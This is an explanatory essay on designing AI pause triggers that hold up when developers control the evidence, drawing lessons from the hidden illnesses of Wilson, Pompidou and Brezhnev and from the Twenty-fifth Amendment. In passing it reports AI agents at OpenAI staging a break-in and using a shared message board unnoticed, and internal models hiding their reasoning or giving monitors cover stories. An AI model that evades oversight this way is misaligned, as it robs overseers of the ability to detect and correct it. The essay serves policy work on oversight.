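# Designing AI emergency triggers that hold up when the controlling party hides the evidence

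## What an emergency trigger is and who holds the evidence

An emergency trigger is a clause that stops or restricts the development of artificial intelligence when a stated danger appears. It can be part of an agreement between states or companies, a licence, or a company's own rules. Its purpose is to settle the response before anyone has money or pride invested in a particular model. But someone still has to notice the danger, and the party best placed to do so is usually the one the clause would stop.

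Suppose an AI developer is bound by the rule "stop if the model can automate AI research". The developer has not released the model, which runs on its own computers, and only its staff can test it. A regulator who suspects that the model has reached the line can do little except ask the developer, which stands to lose a great deal if the answer is yes. The developer is both the constrained party, which the trigger would restrain, and the evidence holder, which controls the facts on which the trigger depends. The model's capability is a hidden condition, a fact that outsiders cannot see directly.

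*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how European, Californian, New York and proposed US federal rules deal with models that a company uses only in-house. Outsiders can learn about a released model without its maker's help, because users complain about it and researchers and competitors examine it, but they have no such access to an in-house model. To show that a law covers a system, a regulator needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it, but the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. One federal bill would let officials request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a very capable internal system in breach of that bill for years,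 and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

The rule in the example is also plausible, because a leading developer is working to bring about the event that would set off the stop. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

### The seven parts of a trigger

A trigger has seven parts, whether or not the drafter thought about all of them. Where the text is silent on one, the constrained party's discretion usually fills the gap. Here is an invented clause, of a kind that looks reasonable on first reading:

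> If the developer's own evaluations convince its safety officer that a model can automate AI research, and the board finds clear evidence that the officer is right, the developer shall stop training stronger models until the officer reports that safeguards are adequate.

| Part | What it settles | In the sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen to start the stop | A model "can automate AI research" |
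| Evidence | Which facts count, and where they come from | "The developer's own evaluations" |
| Initiator | Who may start the procedure | The safety officer |
| Decider | Who rules on whether the event has happened | The board |
| Standard of proof | How strong the evidence must be before the decider may act | "Clear evidence" |
| Interim rule | What the developer may do while the question is open | Training continues until the board's finding |
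| Release condition | What someone must show before the stop ends | The officer "reports that safeguards are adequate" |

A developer that would rather not stop can defeat every one of these.

The developer can interpret the event in a way that its model has not yet met. "Automate" might mean doing most of a researcher's work, or doing all of it with no human involved. The developer can also let the model cross the threshold gradually. In-house models may change daily through further training and new tools, and Kwon and Casper point out that under both the European and the American state rules, the company judges which changes are material. A long series of small changes, each immaterial on its own, may never prompt a new assessment.

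A developer can spoil the evidence without lying. Karnofsky, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), warned that a model which appears to lack a capability may show it under different prompts, after further training or with better tools. A serious test therefore needs skilled people with time to get the best performance out of the model. A developer that gives the job to two junior employees for an afternoon will get a low score and can report it truthfully.

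The safety officer, who initiates the trigger, is an employee and can decide that the results are not worth raising yet. Outsiders who would raise them have not seen them. If the matter does reach the board, the board rules on whatever management provides. The officer has to meet the "clear evidence" standard with the company's own tests, which is demanding because nobody knows how to measure the capability well.

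The interim rule is the flaw a reviewer could most easily miss. Training continues until the board makes its finding, so delaying the finding with arguments or requests for another study allows more training, which is worth money. Studies can be slow even when everyone acts in good faith. Anthropic (2026), explaining a revision of its safety policy, reported that more powerful models were available by the time its studies of biological risk finished.

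The officer also decides whether the release condition is met. The developer could stop on Monday and have its officer report adequate safeguards on Tuesday, and nobody would have the standing to dispute the report.

### Where such clauses appear

Pause agreements between developers or between states are the most ambitious setting for emergency triggers, and so far they are mostly proposals. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In such an agreement, each party holds evidence that all the others need, and each has reason to suspect that a rival is secretly continuing development.

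Under licences and emergency orders, a government decides. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the state to have that power, and several federal bills would grant some form of it. A licence has an advantage over the other settings because the developer needs something from the regulator. The law can place the burden of proof on the applicant, so that missing evidence counts against the applicant.

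Under company rules, the company being constrained writes the trigger, holds the evidence, appoints the decider and can repeal the rules. OpenAI has defended a larger role for the state on this ground. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted its position that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules. Company rules still have the longest record, so they are the best source on how triggers work in practice.

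### If-then commitments

That record begins in 2023, when Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the policies now called if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky called capability X a tripwire. His example was a model able to talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that could meet neither condition should not even keep the model.

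Much of the appeal was political, because people who expected the danger within a year could sign the same commitment as people who never expected it. The sceptics could sign because they thought they would have to do little beyond some testing. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and by the time Karnofsky wrote, sixteen companies had said they would produce something similar. But he did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and he thought it would probably never be possible to rule out completely that a given model had a tripwire capability. He also suggested an escape clause that would let a developer drop its commitments if a less careful rival was close to overtaking it.

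In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, sets out the company's two reasons. The first was that a developer that stops alone falls behind those that do not. The second was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have obliged it to adopt very costly protections or to pause.

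Williams and Freund were less troubled by the change than many critics. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the policy had always contained an escape clause, at first for an "extreme emergency" and later in broader terms. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. That seems fair to Anthropic, but it is discouraging for anyone drafting a trigger. The constrained party has more reason not to find the evidence when the consequence is heavier, so a clause that relies on that party's findings will be least reliable when the stakes are highest.

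Outsiders face the same difficulty with OpenAI's policy. The company has pledged to pause development if a model reaches its "critical" tier. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's own agents might have crossed that threshold, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Altman said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but outsiders cannot tell whether the written trigger played any part in that pause.

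### Four reasons the evidence may be missing

A drafter who writes only "the developer shall not conceal evidence" has lumped together four situations that need different wording.

The party holding the evidence may refuse access to it. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. A refusal is at least visible, so a clause can attach a consequence to it.

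The party holding the evidence may disclose only part of it. California and New York both require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. A summary can be accurate throughout and still omit the most important test. A penalty for false statements will not cover that omission, so the clause has to specify what the developer must hand over.

The holder may falsify records by changing scores or deleting logs. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state's law for checking a company's account against what goes on inside it. Detecting the falsification then depends on a copy of the records that the company does not control, or on an employee willing to talk.

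It is also common for the holder not to know the answer itself. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in its biological testing. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Ignorance can also come from poor supervision. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and the company noticed only after the July break-in. The models may add to the problem. According to sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the most advanced internal systems sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them.

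Inspections and fines for concealment achieve little when nobody knows the answer. It matters more which side the uncertainty counts against. Anthropic resolved its own doubt cautiously by switching on the stricter protections, but it also judged the burden of those protections reasonable. A halt to training would be far more burdensome, so it would be unwise to count on a developer to be as cautious then. A developer that knows the answer can also claim not to, and an outsider will struggle to tell the difference.

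### How far the comparison with sick leaders goes

Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI companies did. Woodrow Wilson, Georges Pompidou and Leonid Brezhnev each stayed in office while gravely ill, and the doctors, relatives and aides around them controlled what everyone else learned. Those who held the evidence of incapacity depended on the leader it would have removed from office. A company's in-house evaluators are in much the same position as a president's personal physician. Because the historical cases are over, one can also compare what the public heard at the time with what came out afterwards.

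The comparison is imperfect in several ways. A company has no body to shield from examination, and an inspector can work around its reasons for keeping outsiders away, mainly trade secrets and security. Far more people know what happens inside a company than ever entered Wilson's sickroom. A second team can also run the same test on the same model, which doctors cannot do with a stroke.

Capability differs from illness in ways that mostly make the drafter's job harder. Leaders are expected to appear in public, so a long absence can serve as an observable proxy for a hidden illness. A developer can keep improving an internal model without ever showing it to outsiders. Evaluators also have no agreed test for "can automate AI research", whereas doctors can often agree on a diagnosis. A developer has a respectable argument for resisting a stop because its rivals would keep going, while a president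 who steps aside is replaced by a deputy. One difference helps the drafter, which is that developers badly want capability and like to tell investors about it, whereas leaders don't want to be ill. The history is therefore a good guide to how evidence holders behave but a poor guide to what a dangerous model looks like.

### Why the matter is pressing in late 2026

Mills reported in November 2026, from more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use might well reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would also remove the complaints, probing and press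 coverage from which regulators learn what a model can do, and the models affected would be those most likely to meet a trigger's condition.

Staff of these companies had already published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026. The statement has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

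The signatories did not ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want one. He said the companies wanted the option to pause, with a third party to support them when the time came. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in a personal comment that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The statement does not specify what event should start a slowdown or who would decide that it had happened.

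## Three concealed illnesses: Wilson, Pompidou and Brezhnev

The United States ran into the same omission in 1919. Under its Constitution, a president's powers passed to the vice president on the president's death, resignation or "inability" to exercise them. Death and resignation are easy to recognise, but the drafters had not defined inability or said who would decide whether a president suffered from it. When Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke that autumn, he stayed in office for another seventeen months.

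Naming someone to decide whether a leader is unfit does not reliably fix the problem. France had a court that could rule on a president's incapacity while Georges Pompidou was dying of blood cancer in the early 1970s, and a dozen or so men in Moscow could have replaced Leonid Brezhnev whenever they agreed to. Both leaders died in office. The three rules failed at different points, and drafters of emergency triggers can learn from each.

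### Wilson: nobody to decide

Wilson's health was poor long before 1919. He had strokes in 1896 and 1906. The University of Arizona Libraries' *Woodrow Wilson*, which draws on a biography by the neuropsychiatrist Edwin Weinstein, reports another in 1913, his first year as president. One doctor thought then that he would not survive his term. Wilson denied or played down each episode.

In September 1919 Wilson was travelling through the western states to build support for the Treaty of Versailles, which would have taken the country into the League of Nations. He lost his train of thought during a speech in Colorado, and his wife Edith and his physician, Dr Cary Grayson, persuaded him to go home. On the morning of 2 October he collapsed in a White House bathroom. A clot had blocked an artery in his brain. According to HistoryNet, the stroke paralysed his left side, reduced his vision, restricted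 his speech and impaired his judgement.

The next day's newspapers reported that the president was ill and recovering but gave few details. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, had not seen him for about a month and asked Joseph Tumulty, Wilson's secretary, what had happened. Tumulty admitted that Wilson was in a bad way and pointed to his own left side. Lansing replied that if the president was disabled, Vice President Thomas Marshall would have to take over. Tumulty shouted that he would not "be a party to ousting him", and he and Grayson vowed to deny that Wilson was disabled. So within a day of the stroke, Lansing had a good idea of what had happened but knew that the witnesses would contradict him.

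Lansing called the cabinet together on 6 October and asked who was to decide whether the president was disabled. He also asked whether the cabinet should run the executive branch in the president's absence, but the meeting settled neither question.

The cabinet members then sent for Grayson. He told them that Wilson's mind was "not only clear but very active" and that the trouble was indigestion and "a depleted nervous system". According to the University of Arizona Libraries, he refused to sign any official notice of disability. He also protested that Lansing had no authority to summon the cabinet without the president's knowledge. Lansing could tell that the doctor was avoiding specifics, but he had no medical facts of his own. At the end of the meeting, the secretary of war asked Grayson to give Wilson the cabinet's best wishes.

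No law required Grayson's signature, but it mattered because the Constitution didn't say who should decide whether a president was incapacitated, and a doctor's word was the nearest thing to a ruling. Vice President Marshall also relied on Grayson. Afraid of looking like a usurper, he resolved to step in only if Congress declared Wilson incapacitated and both Edith Wilson and Grayson agreed. That gave a veto to the two people who were hiding the illness. Marshall complained in private that they kept information from him, and when he came to the White House to wish Wilson well, Edith Wilson turned him away.

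Goldstein (2016), in *Vice-presidential behavior in a disability crisis*, finds Marshall's conduct understandable given the constitutional, political and factual constraints on him, though many people have called it timid. If Marshall had announced that he was taking over and Wilson had replied that he felt fine, two men would have claimed the same powers, and the country would have had no agreed way to choose between them.

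The president's household let outsiders see him, but on its own terms. The king and queen of Belgium were touring the country, and a visiting head of state expected to call at the White House. Edith Wilson and Grayson received them on 30 October in a dim room with the curtains drawn. A blanket covered Wilson's useless left arm, and the staff seated the visitors on his right, where he could see them. He managed to talk for fifteen minutes, and the newspapers reported the visit favourably.

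The second viewing was riskier. On 5 December Lansing admitted to the Senate's foreign relations committee that he had had no contact with Wilson for about three months. Wilson's aides wanted to prevent an inquiry, so they let two of the committee's members see him. One was Albert Fall, a Republican who often fought with Wilson. When Fall said that he was praying for him, Wilson joked, "Which way, Senator?" The meeting made the front pages, but Fall did most of the talking during the forty minutes, and neither senator examined anything. An AI developer that invites inspectors to watch a demonstration, and picks the tasks itself, gives them about as little evidence.

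The ordinary business of government provided better evidence, because the household could not stage it so easily. Wilson did not appear before Congress on 2 December to deliver his annual message. Tumulty had written the text, and the speaker of the House remarked that he "didn't see any trace of the president" in it. Twenty-eight bills became law without Wilson's signature. Memoranda came back to departments with notes in Edith Wilson's handwriting, and she, not her husband, interviewed the new treasury secretary. Many people noticed these things, but no rule attached any consequence to them, so they fed rumours that the president had gone mad or caught syphilis.

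In February 1920 Wilson forced Lansing to resign for calling the October meeting, writing that only the president could summon the heads of departments. Lansing's colleagues could see that the one official who had tried to start a procedure had lost his job for it. Two months later Wilson met his cabinet for the first time since the stroke. His treasury secretary thought he had trouble keeping his mind on the discussion. Wilson nevertheless completed his second term in March 1921, and had even considered seeking a third.

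### Pompidou: a court that only his ministers could ask

The French constitution of 1958 dealt with Lansing's first question. Under Article 7 (Assemblée nationale, *Constitution*), the Constitutional Council can find the president incapacitated, but only if the government refers the matter to it. Under Article 8 (reproduced in University of Bari, *Titre II Le Président de la République*), the president appoints the prime minister and, on the prime minister's proposal, the other ministers. The ministers who would have to refer the president to the Council therefore owe their posts to the president.

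Pompidou won the presidency in 1969, aged 57, for a seven-year term. He developed Waldenström's disease, a cancer of the blood. His only son, Professor Alain Pompidou, described the doctors' response in Le Quotidien du médecin's *Pompidou et le secret de Waldenström* (2022). When the doctors reached the diagnosis, a medical council decided to tell neither the president nor his wife, and to publish nothing. They told only the son, who had to present the latest test results to his father every two months.

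This is one man's recollection, and he had a family reputation to protect. It is also hard to believe that a president who saw test results every two months suspected nothing. But if the account is even roughly right, the constrained party and the evidence holder were partly different people. Pompidou could not have disclosed a diagnosis that his doctors were keeping from him, and a clause that penalized him for hiding it would have penalized the wrong person. Similarly, a company's evaluation team can soften a result before it reaches the chief executive.

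For two years, the public received bulletins that mentioned bouts of influenza and anal thromboses. Alain Pompidou insisted that all of this was true, if incomplete. A journalist could have checked every line and found no lie. The bulletins explained the president's absences but left out the disease that would kill him, so they were arguably more misleading than silence, which would at least have prompted questions.

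François Mitterrand, president from 1981 to 1995, went further in hiding his illness. Within months of his election, doctors found that he had prostate cancer, but his physician, Claude Gubler, kept signing bulletins that presented him as healthy. Alain Pompidou called those bulletins complete but false, and said his father's had been true but incomplete.

By 1973 television viewers could see that Pompidou was unwell. His treatment had swollen his face and he walked with difficulty, which was obvious when he met Richard Nixon in Iceland that spring. The encyclopedia article *Illness and death of Georges Pompidou* notes that secrecy about the cause led to rumours. His swollen face was a sign of illness, but it did not prove that he was unable to do his job. No viewer, journalist or opposition deputy could put that question to the Constitutional Council, and the government, which could, never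 did. On 2 April 1974 an infection of the blood killed Pompidou within hours, at the age of 62.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that loyal ministers protected their patron. If the doctors told only the son, the ministers may have lacked both the diagnosis and the will to act, and nobody can now separate the two explanations. But the constitution gave no one else a way to start the procedure, so a minister who was loyal, frightened or ignorant could block it by doing nothing, and would never have to explain why.

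France amended Article 7 two years later. The Sénat's *Projet de loi constitutionnelle modifiant l'article 7 de la Constitution* lets the Constitutional Council postpone an election when a candidate dies or becomes incapacitated. The government kept the power to refer the question of a sitting president's incapacity to the Council.

### Brezhnev: the men who could act preferred not to

The Soviet Union had no written procedure for an incapacitated leader. In theory, the Communist Party's Central Committee, which had more than 300 voting members, elected the general secretary. The CIA assessment *The Soviet Political Succession* (1982) found that in practice the Politburo, the small group at the top of the party, made the decision, and that neither law nor precedent defined the general secretary's powers.

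The lack of a procedure had not stopped the Politburo from removing a leader before. In 1964 Brezhnev and his colleagues removed Nikita Khrushchev, citing "his old age and poor health". The historian Roy Medvedev (1997) points out in *The Body Politic* that Khrushchev was in vigorous health at the time. The Politburo had the power to retire a leader, a recent precedent for doing so, and an official justification it could reuse.

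The best record of Brezhnev's decline comes from his front office, where secretaries logged his arrivals, calls and visitors every day. Dönninghaus and Savin (2021), in *A Riddle Wrapped in a Mystery*, combined those logs with his diaries and with memoirs. They found that he often worked twelve hours a day until the end of 1974, despite a bad heart and worsening insomnia. In 1972 he spent 46 days in hospital, went home for a couple of hours, and then flew to Hungary on an official visit. Newspapers and television presented him throughout as fit and busy.

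Brezhnev's health worsened sharply in late 1974. After meeting President Ford near Vladivostok, he took a train towards Mongolia, where he had a severe collapse. His bodyguard described it as a failure of blood supply to the brain that left him out of his senses. He entered hospital on 26 December and stayed for nearly six weeks.

Dr Yevgeny Chazov, who ran the Kremlin's medical service, later wrote that Brezhnev was already losing his capacity for analysis and his quick reactions in the first half of 1974. He said the breakdowns became impossible to hide, and people around the leader attributed them sometimes to heart attacks and sometimes to politics. In another passage, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Before Putin, a String of Unhealthy Russian Leaders*, Chazov recalled that it was getting harder "for us to maintain even the appearance" of an active and intelligent leader. That "us" included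 Chazov, who was part of the concealment and took orders from his patient. A January 1977 diary entry published by the National Security Archive describes Brezhnev summoning Chazov to instruct him about the care of another sick Politburo member.

A memoir by someone in that position is weak evidence of what he told his superiors, but there is also an official record. On 17 February 1975 the Politburo held an emergency session on Brezhnev's working routine and agreed unanimously that it had to relieve him of systematic overwork and protect his health "in the interests of the party and the country". So the leadership knew about his poor health almost eight years before he died, and chose to reduce his workload and keep him in office.

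His colleagues then arranged the work of government around his absence. Brezhnev came to his offices only seven times that February. Konstantin Chernenko, who ran the party's General Department, took control of access to him, and by November 1975 the official Anatoly Chernyaev was complaining in his diary that Brezhnev's own aides could not reach him even by telephone. In January 1977 Brezhnev took three days to return a call from the head of the government. The foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, the defence minister Dmitri Ustinov and the KGB chief Yuri Andropov took over most foreign policy. When *Pravda* needed Brezhnev's answers to questions about Afghanistan in 1980, a committee drafted them and sent them to Chernenko. Chernenko's position was by then much like Edith Wilson's sixty years earlier. *The Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev 1980* describes him as the only person, apart from a stenographer,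 who still saw Brezhnev face to face.

Puchenkov (2023), in *Political Portrait of Brezhnev*, concludes that Brezhnev asked to retire more than once and that the Politburo ignored him. Its members expected to keep their posts for as long as he kept his, whatever his condition. They also feared a trap, since a leader who offers to resign may be watching to see who looks pleased. That fear had some basis, because in 1978 Brezhnev gave a medal to the chess champion Anatoly Karpov and jokingly advised him that a man who has taken the crown should hold on to it. Puchenkov relies partly on interviews with Brezhnev's bodyguard, photographer and household staff, who were fond of him, and can only suppose that the requests became sincere at some point.

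Some of the people who would have to judge a leader's fitness were more deeply involved than that. Brezhnev had come to depend on sedatives, and Dönninghaus and Savin found diary entries in which he recorded receiving pills from Andropov, a Politburo member who would later succeed him. Because Andropov had supplied the drugs, he was poorly placed to rule that Brezhnev was unfit.

### What Washington could see

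In Brezhnev's case, unlike the other two, a wealthy foreign government tried for years to work out his hidden condition from outside. The effort was serious because he controlled a nuclear arsenal, but the results were mixed.

American officials had observable proxies for Brezhnev's health, above all his long disappearances from public view. By April 1978 they also had a list of illnesses, which NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. has list of Brezhnev ills* gave as emphysema, gout, an irregular heartbeat and a non-fatal form of leukaemia. The intelligence sources thought he was coping reasonably well. The list did not include the damaged circulation to the brain or the sedative habit that his doctor and bodyguard later described.

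Reports of Brezhnev's health were much worse three years later. In September 1981 Richard Allen told Ronald Reagan, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that a group was propping Brezhnev up "politically as well as physically". The memorandum's source had learned that aides sometimes had to escort Brezhnev from meetings because he was incoherent, and that his interpreter would answer questions without waiting for him to reply.

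In April 1982, after studying appointments, rumours and the order in which officials stood at a funeral, the CIA judged that Brezhnev had "clearly demonstrated that he still controls events". But by August the CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* (1982) said that Andropov's promotion suggested Brezhnev could no longer dictate who would succeed him. The agency saw a growing gap between his formal authority and his actual power. It thought he might retire at the next meeting of the Central Committee, but admitted that the evidence was inconclusive and that outsiders would struggle to tell a voluntary resignation from a forced one. Brezhnev was still general secretary when he died on 10 November.

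The memorandum and the April assessment do not strictly contradict each other. One concerned whether Brezhnev could follow a conversation, and the other whether his side was winning. The Kremlin's seating plans could help with the second question but were nearly useless for the first. People watching an AI company from outside are prone to the same mistake, because a hiring spree or a large chip purchase may show that the company is doing well without showing what its unreleased model can do.

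Even a good proxy can have an innocent explanation. In April 1982 Chazov did not appear at a session where Western correspondents expected him to take questions on health. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet puzzle deepens*, officials told them that he had broken his leg three weeks earlier. This may have been true, but the correspondents could not check it, and the Soviet authorities had no obligation to send another doctor.

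### Reasons to be careful with these cases

Historians do not agree on how incapable any of these men was. The White House usher Ike Hoover, who had seen Wilson almost daily for years, thought that after the stroke he was never "more than a shadow of his former self". Time's *Brezhnev* describes Brezhnev's wife guiding his hand as he signed documents. Edith Wilson maintained that she never made a decision on public affairs and only chose which papers her husband saw. HistoryNet describes Wilson as severely compromised but accepts that the extent will never be known. Weinstein believed that a healthy Wilson would have compromised with the Senate and saved the treaty, which is plausible but cannot be tested.

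The accounts of Brezhnev disagree more. Medvedev calls him "nothing more than a sick puppet" and says he could not speak for two months in early 1975. That is hard to reconcile with the office logs, which show him at work in February. Dönninghaus and Savin write that his capacity came and went. On 24 May 1977 Chernyaev found him brisk and his speech clear and businesslike, but on 1 June he could only read out a text in large letters. Puchenkov adds that Brezhnev made his worst mistake, the invasion of Afghanistan, in these years, but also firmly refused to invade Poland, which was a sound decision.

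A panel of honest doctors might have found Brezhnev fit for office on that day in May and unfit a week later. Such fluctuation makes any rule that relies on a single examination less reliable, and an evidence holder who controls the schedule can easily exploit it by choosing a good day.

A president can be ill and still able to govern. Pompidou's doctors concealed a diagnosis, but no document discussed here shows that he was unable to govern before his last hours. Mitterrand had cancer for almost all of his presidency and completed two seven-year terms. A rule that removed presidents diagnosed with cancer would have been far easier to apply than one based on incapacity, but it would have ended his presidency in its first year. Drafters of AI triggers are similarly tempted to rely on test scores, because a score is easier to prove than a danger.

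Not everyone who hid these illnesses was a schemer. Wilson's wife said one of his doctors had advised her that resignation would take away his greatest incentive to recover. She told some visitors she was turning away, "I am not thinking of the country now. I am thinking of my husband." She probably meant it, but the effect on the country was the same. A trigger that works only against people with bad motives would have failed in her case.

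The sample is also biased, since all three cases are famous because the secret came out. Concealments that succeeded completely are missing from the history books, and so are most of the occasions when a leader fell ill and handed over power without controversy. We therefore can't estimate from these three cases how often such rules fail.

Boris Yeltsin is a partial exception. In September 1996 he told Russians on television that he needed a heart operation, and his prime minister held all the presidential powers, including control of nuclear weapons, during the surgery, as The Moscow Times reported. The transfer went smoothly because Yeltsin wanted it. But he disclosed his illness only after winning re-election in July, when the news could no longer affect the result. Medvedev notes that just before the vote, Yeltsin's staff had passed off a heart attack as a cold.

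A better rule might not have helped. The Wilson scholar Arthur Link thought that the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the later American provision on presidential inability, would have made no difference in 1919. Goldstein thinks it would have helped, though he expects that a similar case today would still strain the system. Link's view has some merit, because even if Lansing's colleagues had held the power to vote on 6 October, they would have been relying on Grayson's description of a clear mind and an upset stomach.

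The three failures overlap, since Wilson's cabinet depended on him just as Pompidou's ministers did. The table pairs each failure with the case that best illustrates it and a version that could appear in an AI clause.

| Failure | Clearest case | How it kept the leader in place | The same flaw in an AI clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decider | Wilson | The Constitution mentioned "inability" but gave nobody the power to find it, so the cabinet and the vice president deferred to the doctor and the wife | Development must stop "if a model becomes dangerous", and the text names no one to rule that it has |
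| A dependent initiator | Pompidou | A court could rule, but only ministers who owed him their posts could ask it to | Only a safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss may refer a model for review |
| A decider who gains from concealment | Brezhnev | The Politburo knew that he was failing and kept him, because his departure would have put its members' own posts at risk | The board rules on the danger, and its members hold shares that would lose value in a stop |

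## How succession law settles disputed incapacity

After President Kennedy's assassination in 1963, Congress took up the problem that Wilson's cabinet had failed to solve. Dwight Eisenhower had tried to work around it in 1958, after several serious illnesses, by agreeing with his vice president, Richard Nixon, that Nixon would act as president if Eisenhower became unable to serve. That agreement did not bind their successors, so Senator Birch Bayh led Congress in writing a constitutional amendment, which the states ratified in 1967 as the Twenty-fifth.

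Procedures in other countries differ a good deal in who may start them, but how they treat silence matters most to a drafter of AI triggers, because a party that holds the evidence can usually do nothing without hurting its position.

### The Twenty-fifth Amendment, step by step

Section 3 of the amendment deals with a president who admits to being unable to serve. The president writes to the leaders of both houses of Congress, the vice president takes over, and a second letter takes the powers back. Section 4 deals with a president who cannot or will not step aside. Neale (2018), in *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, describes the procedure in detail:

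1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the 15 executive departments, so at least eight of them, declare in writing that the president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". They send the declaration to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate.
2. The vice president immediately becomes acting president. Nobody has to prove anything first. The president keeps the office but loses its powers.
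3. The president may reply, at any time, with a written declaration that no inability exists.
4. The vice president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to repeat their declaration. If they let the four days pass, the president gets the powers back.
5. If they repeat it, Congress decides. It must assemble within 48 hours if it is not in session, and then has 21 days. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of the members voting in each house find the president unable to serve.

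The contest can take 27 days from the president's reply to the last possible vote. Nine people can start it, but keeping the president out afterwards takes more votes than impeachment, which needs only a simple majority in the House. This makes it fairly easy to remove the president's powers for a month but very hard to remove them for longer. An AI trigger could sensibly copy this, because thin evidence might justify suspending a training run for 27 days but not banning it for a year.

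The effect of silence depends on whether the president has replied. A president who never replies stays out of power, which is sensible if the president is in a coma. Once the president has replied, silence favors the president, who returns to power if department heads miss the four-day deadline or Congress doesn't vote within 21 days. Richard Poff, a congressman who helped frame the amendment, thought it useful that Congress could restore a president by not voting, without publicly rebuking the vice president. That default is defensible for someone the voters chose, but a developer has no such mandate. Under a copy of the 21-day rule, a developer would need only an ally who could keep the matter off the agenda for three weeks.

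A president who loses the vote can send another declaration the next day and restart the contest. This does limited damage because the vice president keeps the president's powers through every round. Repeated challenges would be far more serious under an AI clause that let training continue during each appeal.

### Who is in charge during the four days

In *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, a set of essays by the law professors Kalt and Pozen, Brian Kalt argues that the vice president stays in charge for four days after the president sends the reply. The text says that the president "shall resume" the powers of the office "unless" the vice president and department heads object within that time. This could easily be taken to mean that the president resumes at once and loses the powers again if they object. Kalt notes that the drafters wrote "unless", not "until and unless", and he finds even clearer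 support for his reading in the record of their debates.

Kalt also considers the passage badly drafted. A defiant president would have a strong incentive to prefer the wrong reading and little reason to look up the 1965 debates. Even Neale's report, written for Congress, is inconsistent. In its summary, the president resumes office on sending the letter, but in the main text, the president waits four days.

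In that time, a president who claimed to be back in charge might fire the department heads before they could repeat their declaration, and appoint loyalists as acting heads. A 1965 House committee report would have let acting heads vote, but David Pozen finds that the amendment's supporters never agreed on the point. The country could then have two people claiming the presidency and two rival cabinets.

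A drafter of an AI trigger can avoid most of this with two sentences. One would read "Training stays suspended until the decider rules." The other would fix the deciding body's membership at the first declaration, so that the developer cannot replace members partway through. Specifying when a notice takes effect would also help. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026) says the vice president takes over once the letter is sent, whereas Neale thinks the congressional leaders must receive it. A few hours of doubt would matter if the developer could use that time to copy a model to computers abroad.

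### Why nobody defined "unable"

At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, John Dickinson asked what "disability" meant and "who is to be the judge of it". No answer is on record. Kalt and Pozen point out that the drafters of the Twenty-fifth Amendment largely answered the question of who judges disability but did not address what it means.

The framers of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment deliberately left "inability" undefined. Fordham Law News (2017) quotes John Feerick, a legal scholar who worked on the amendment with Bayh, on the judgment that "a rigid constitutional definition was undesirable" because inability could take many forms. Bayh spoke of a president who could not make or communicate decisions about his own competence, and thought that thirty minutes of unconsciousness could be enough if missiles were on their way. Poff added a president whose mental condition prevented him from making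 any rational decision, including the decision to stand aside. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024), the framers did not mean to cover unpopularity, poor judgment or laziness.

Many cases fall between clear ability and clear inability. The Just Security article, by a clinic at Yale Law School, describes three readings of "unable". The narrowest requires a diagnosis, and the broadest lets nine officials decide what the word means. The clinic prefers to let officials infer a medical inability from conduct, such as a documented pattern of highly erratic decisions or repeated incoherence. A single bad episode or a shorter working day would probably not be enough.

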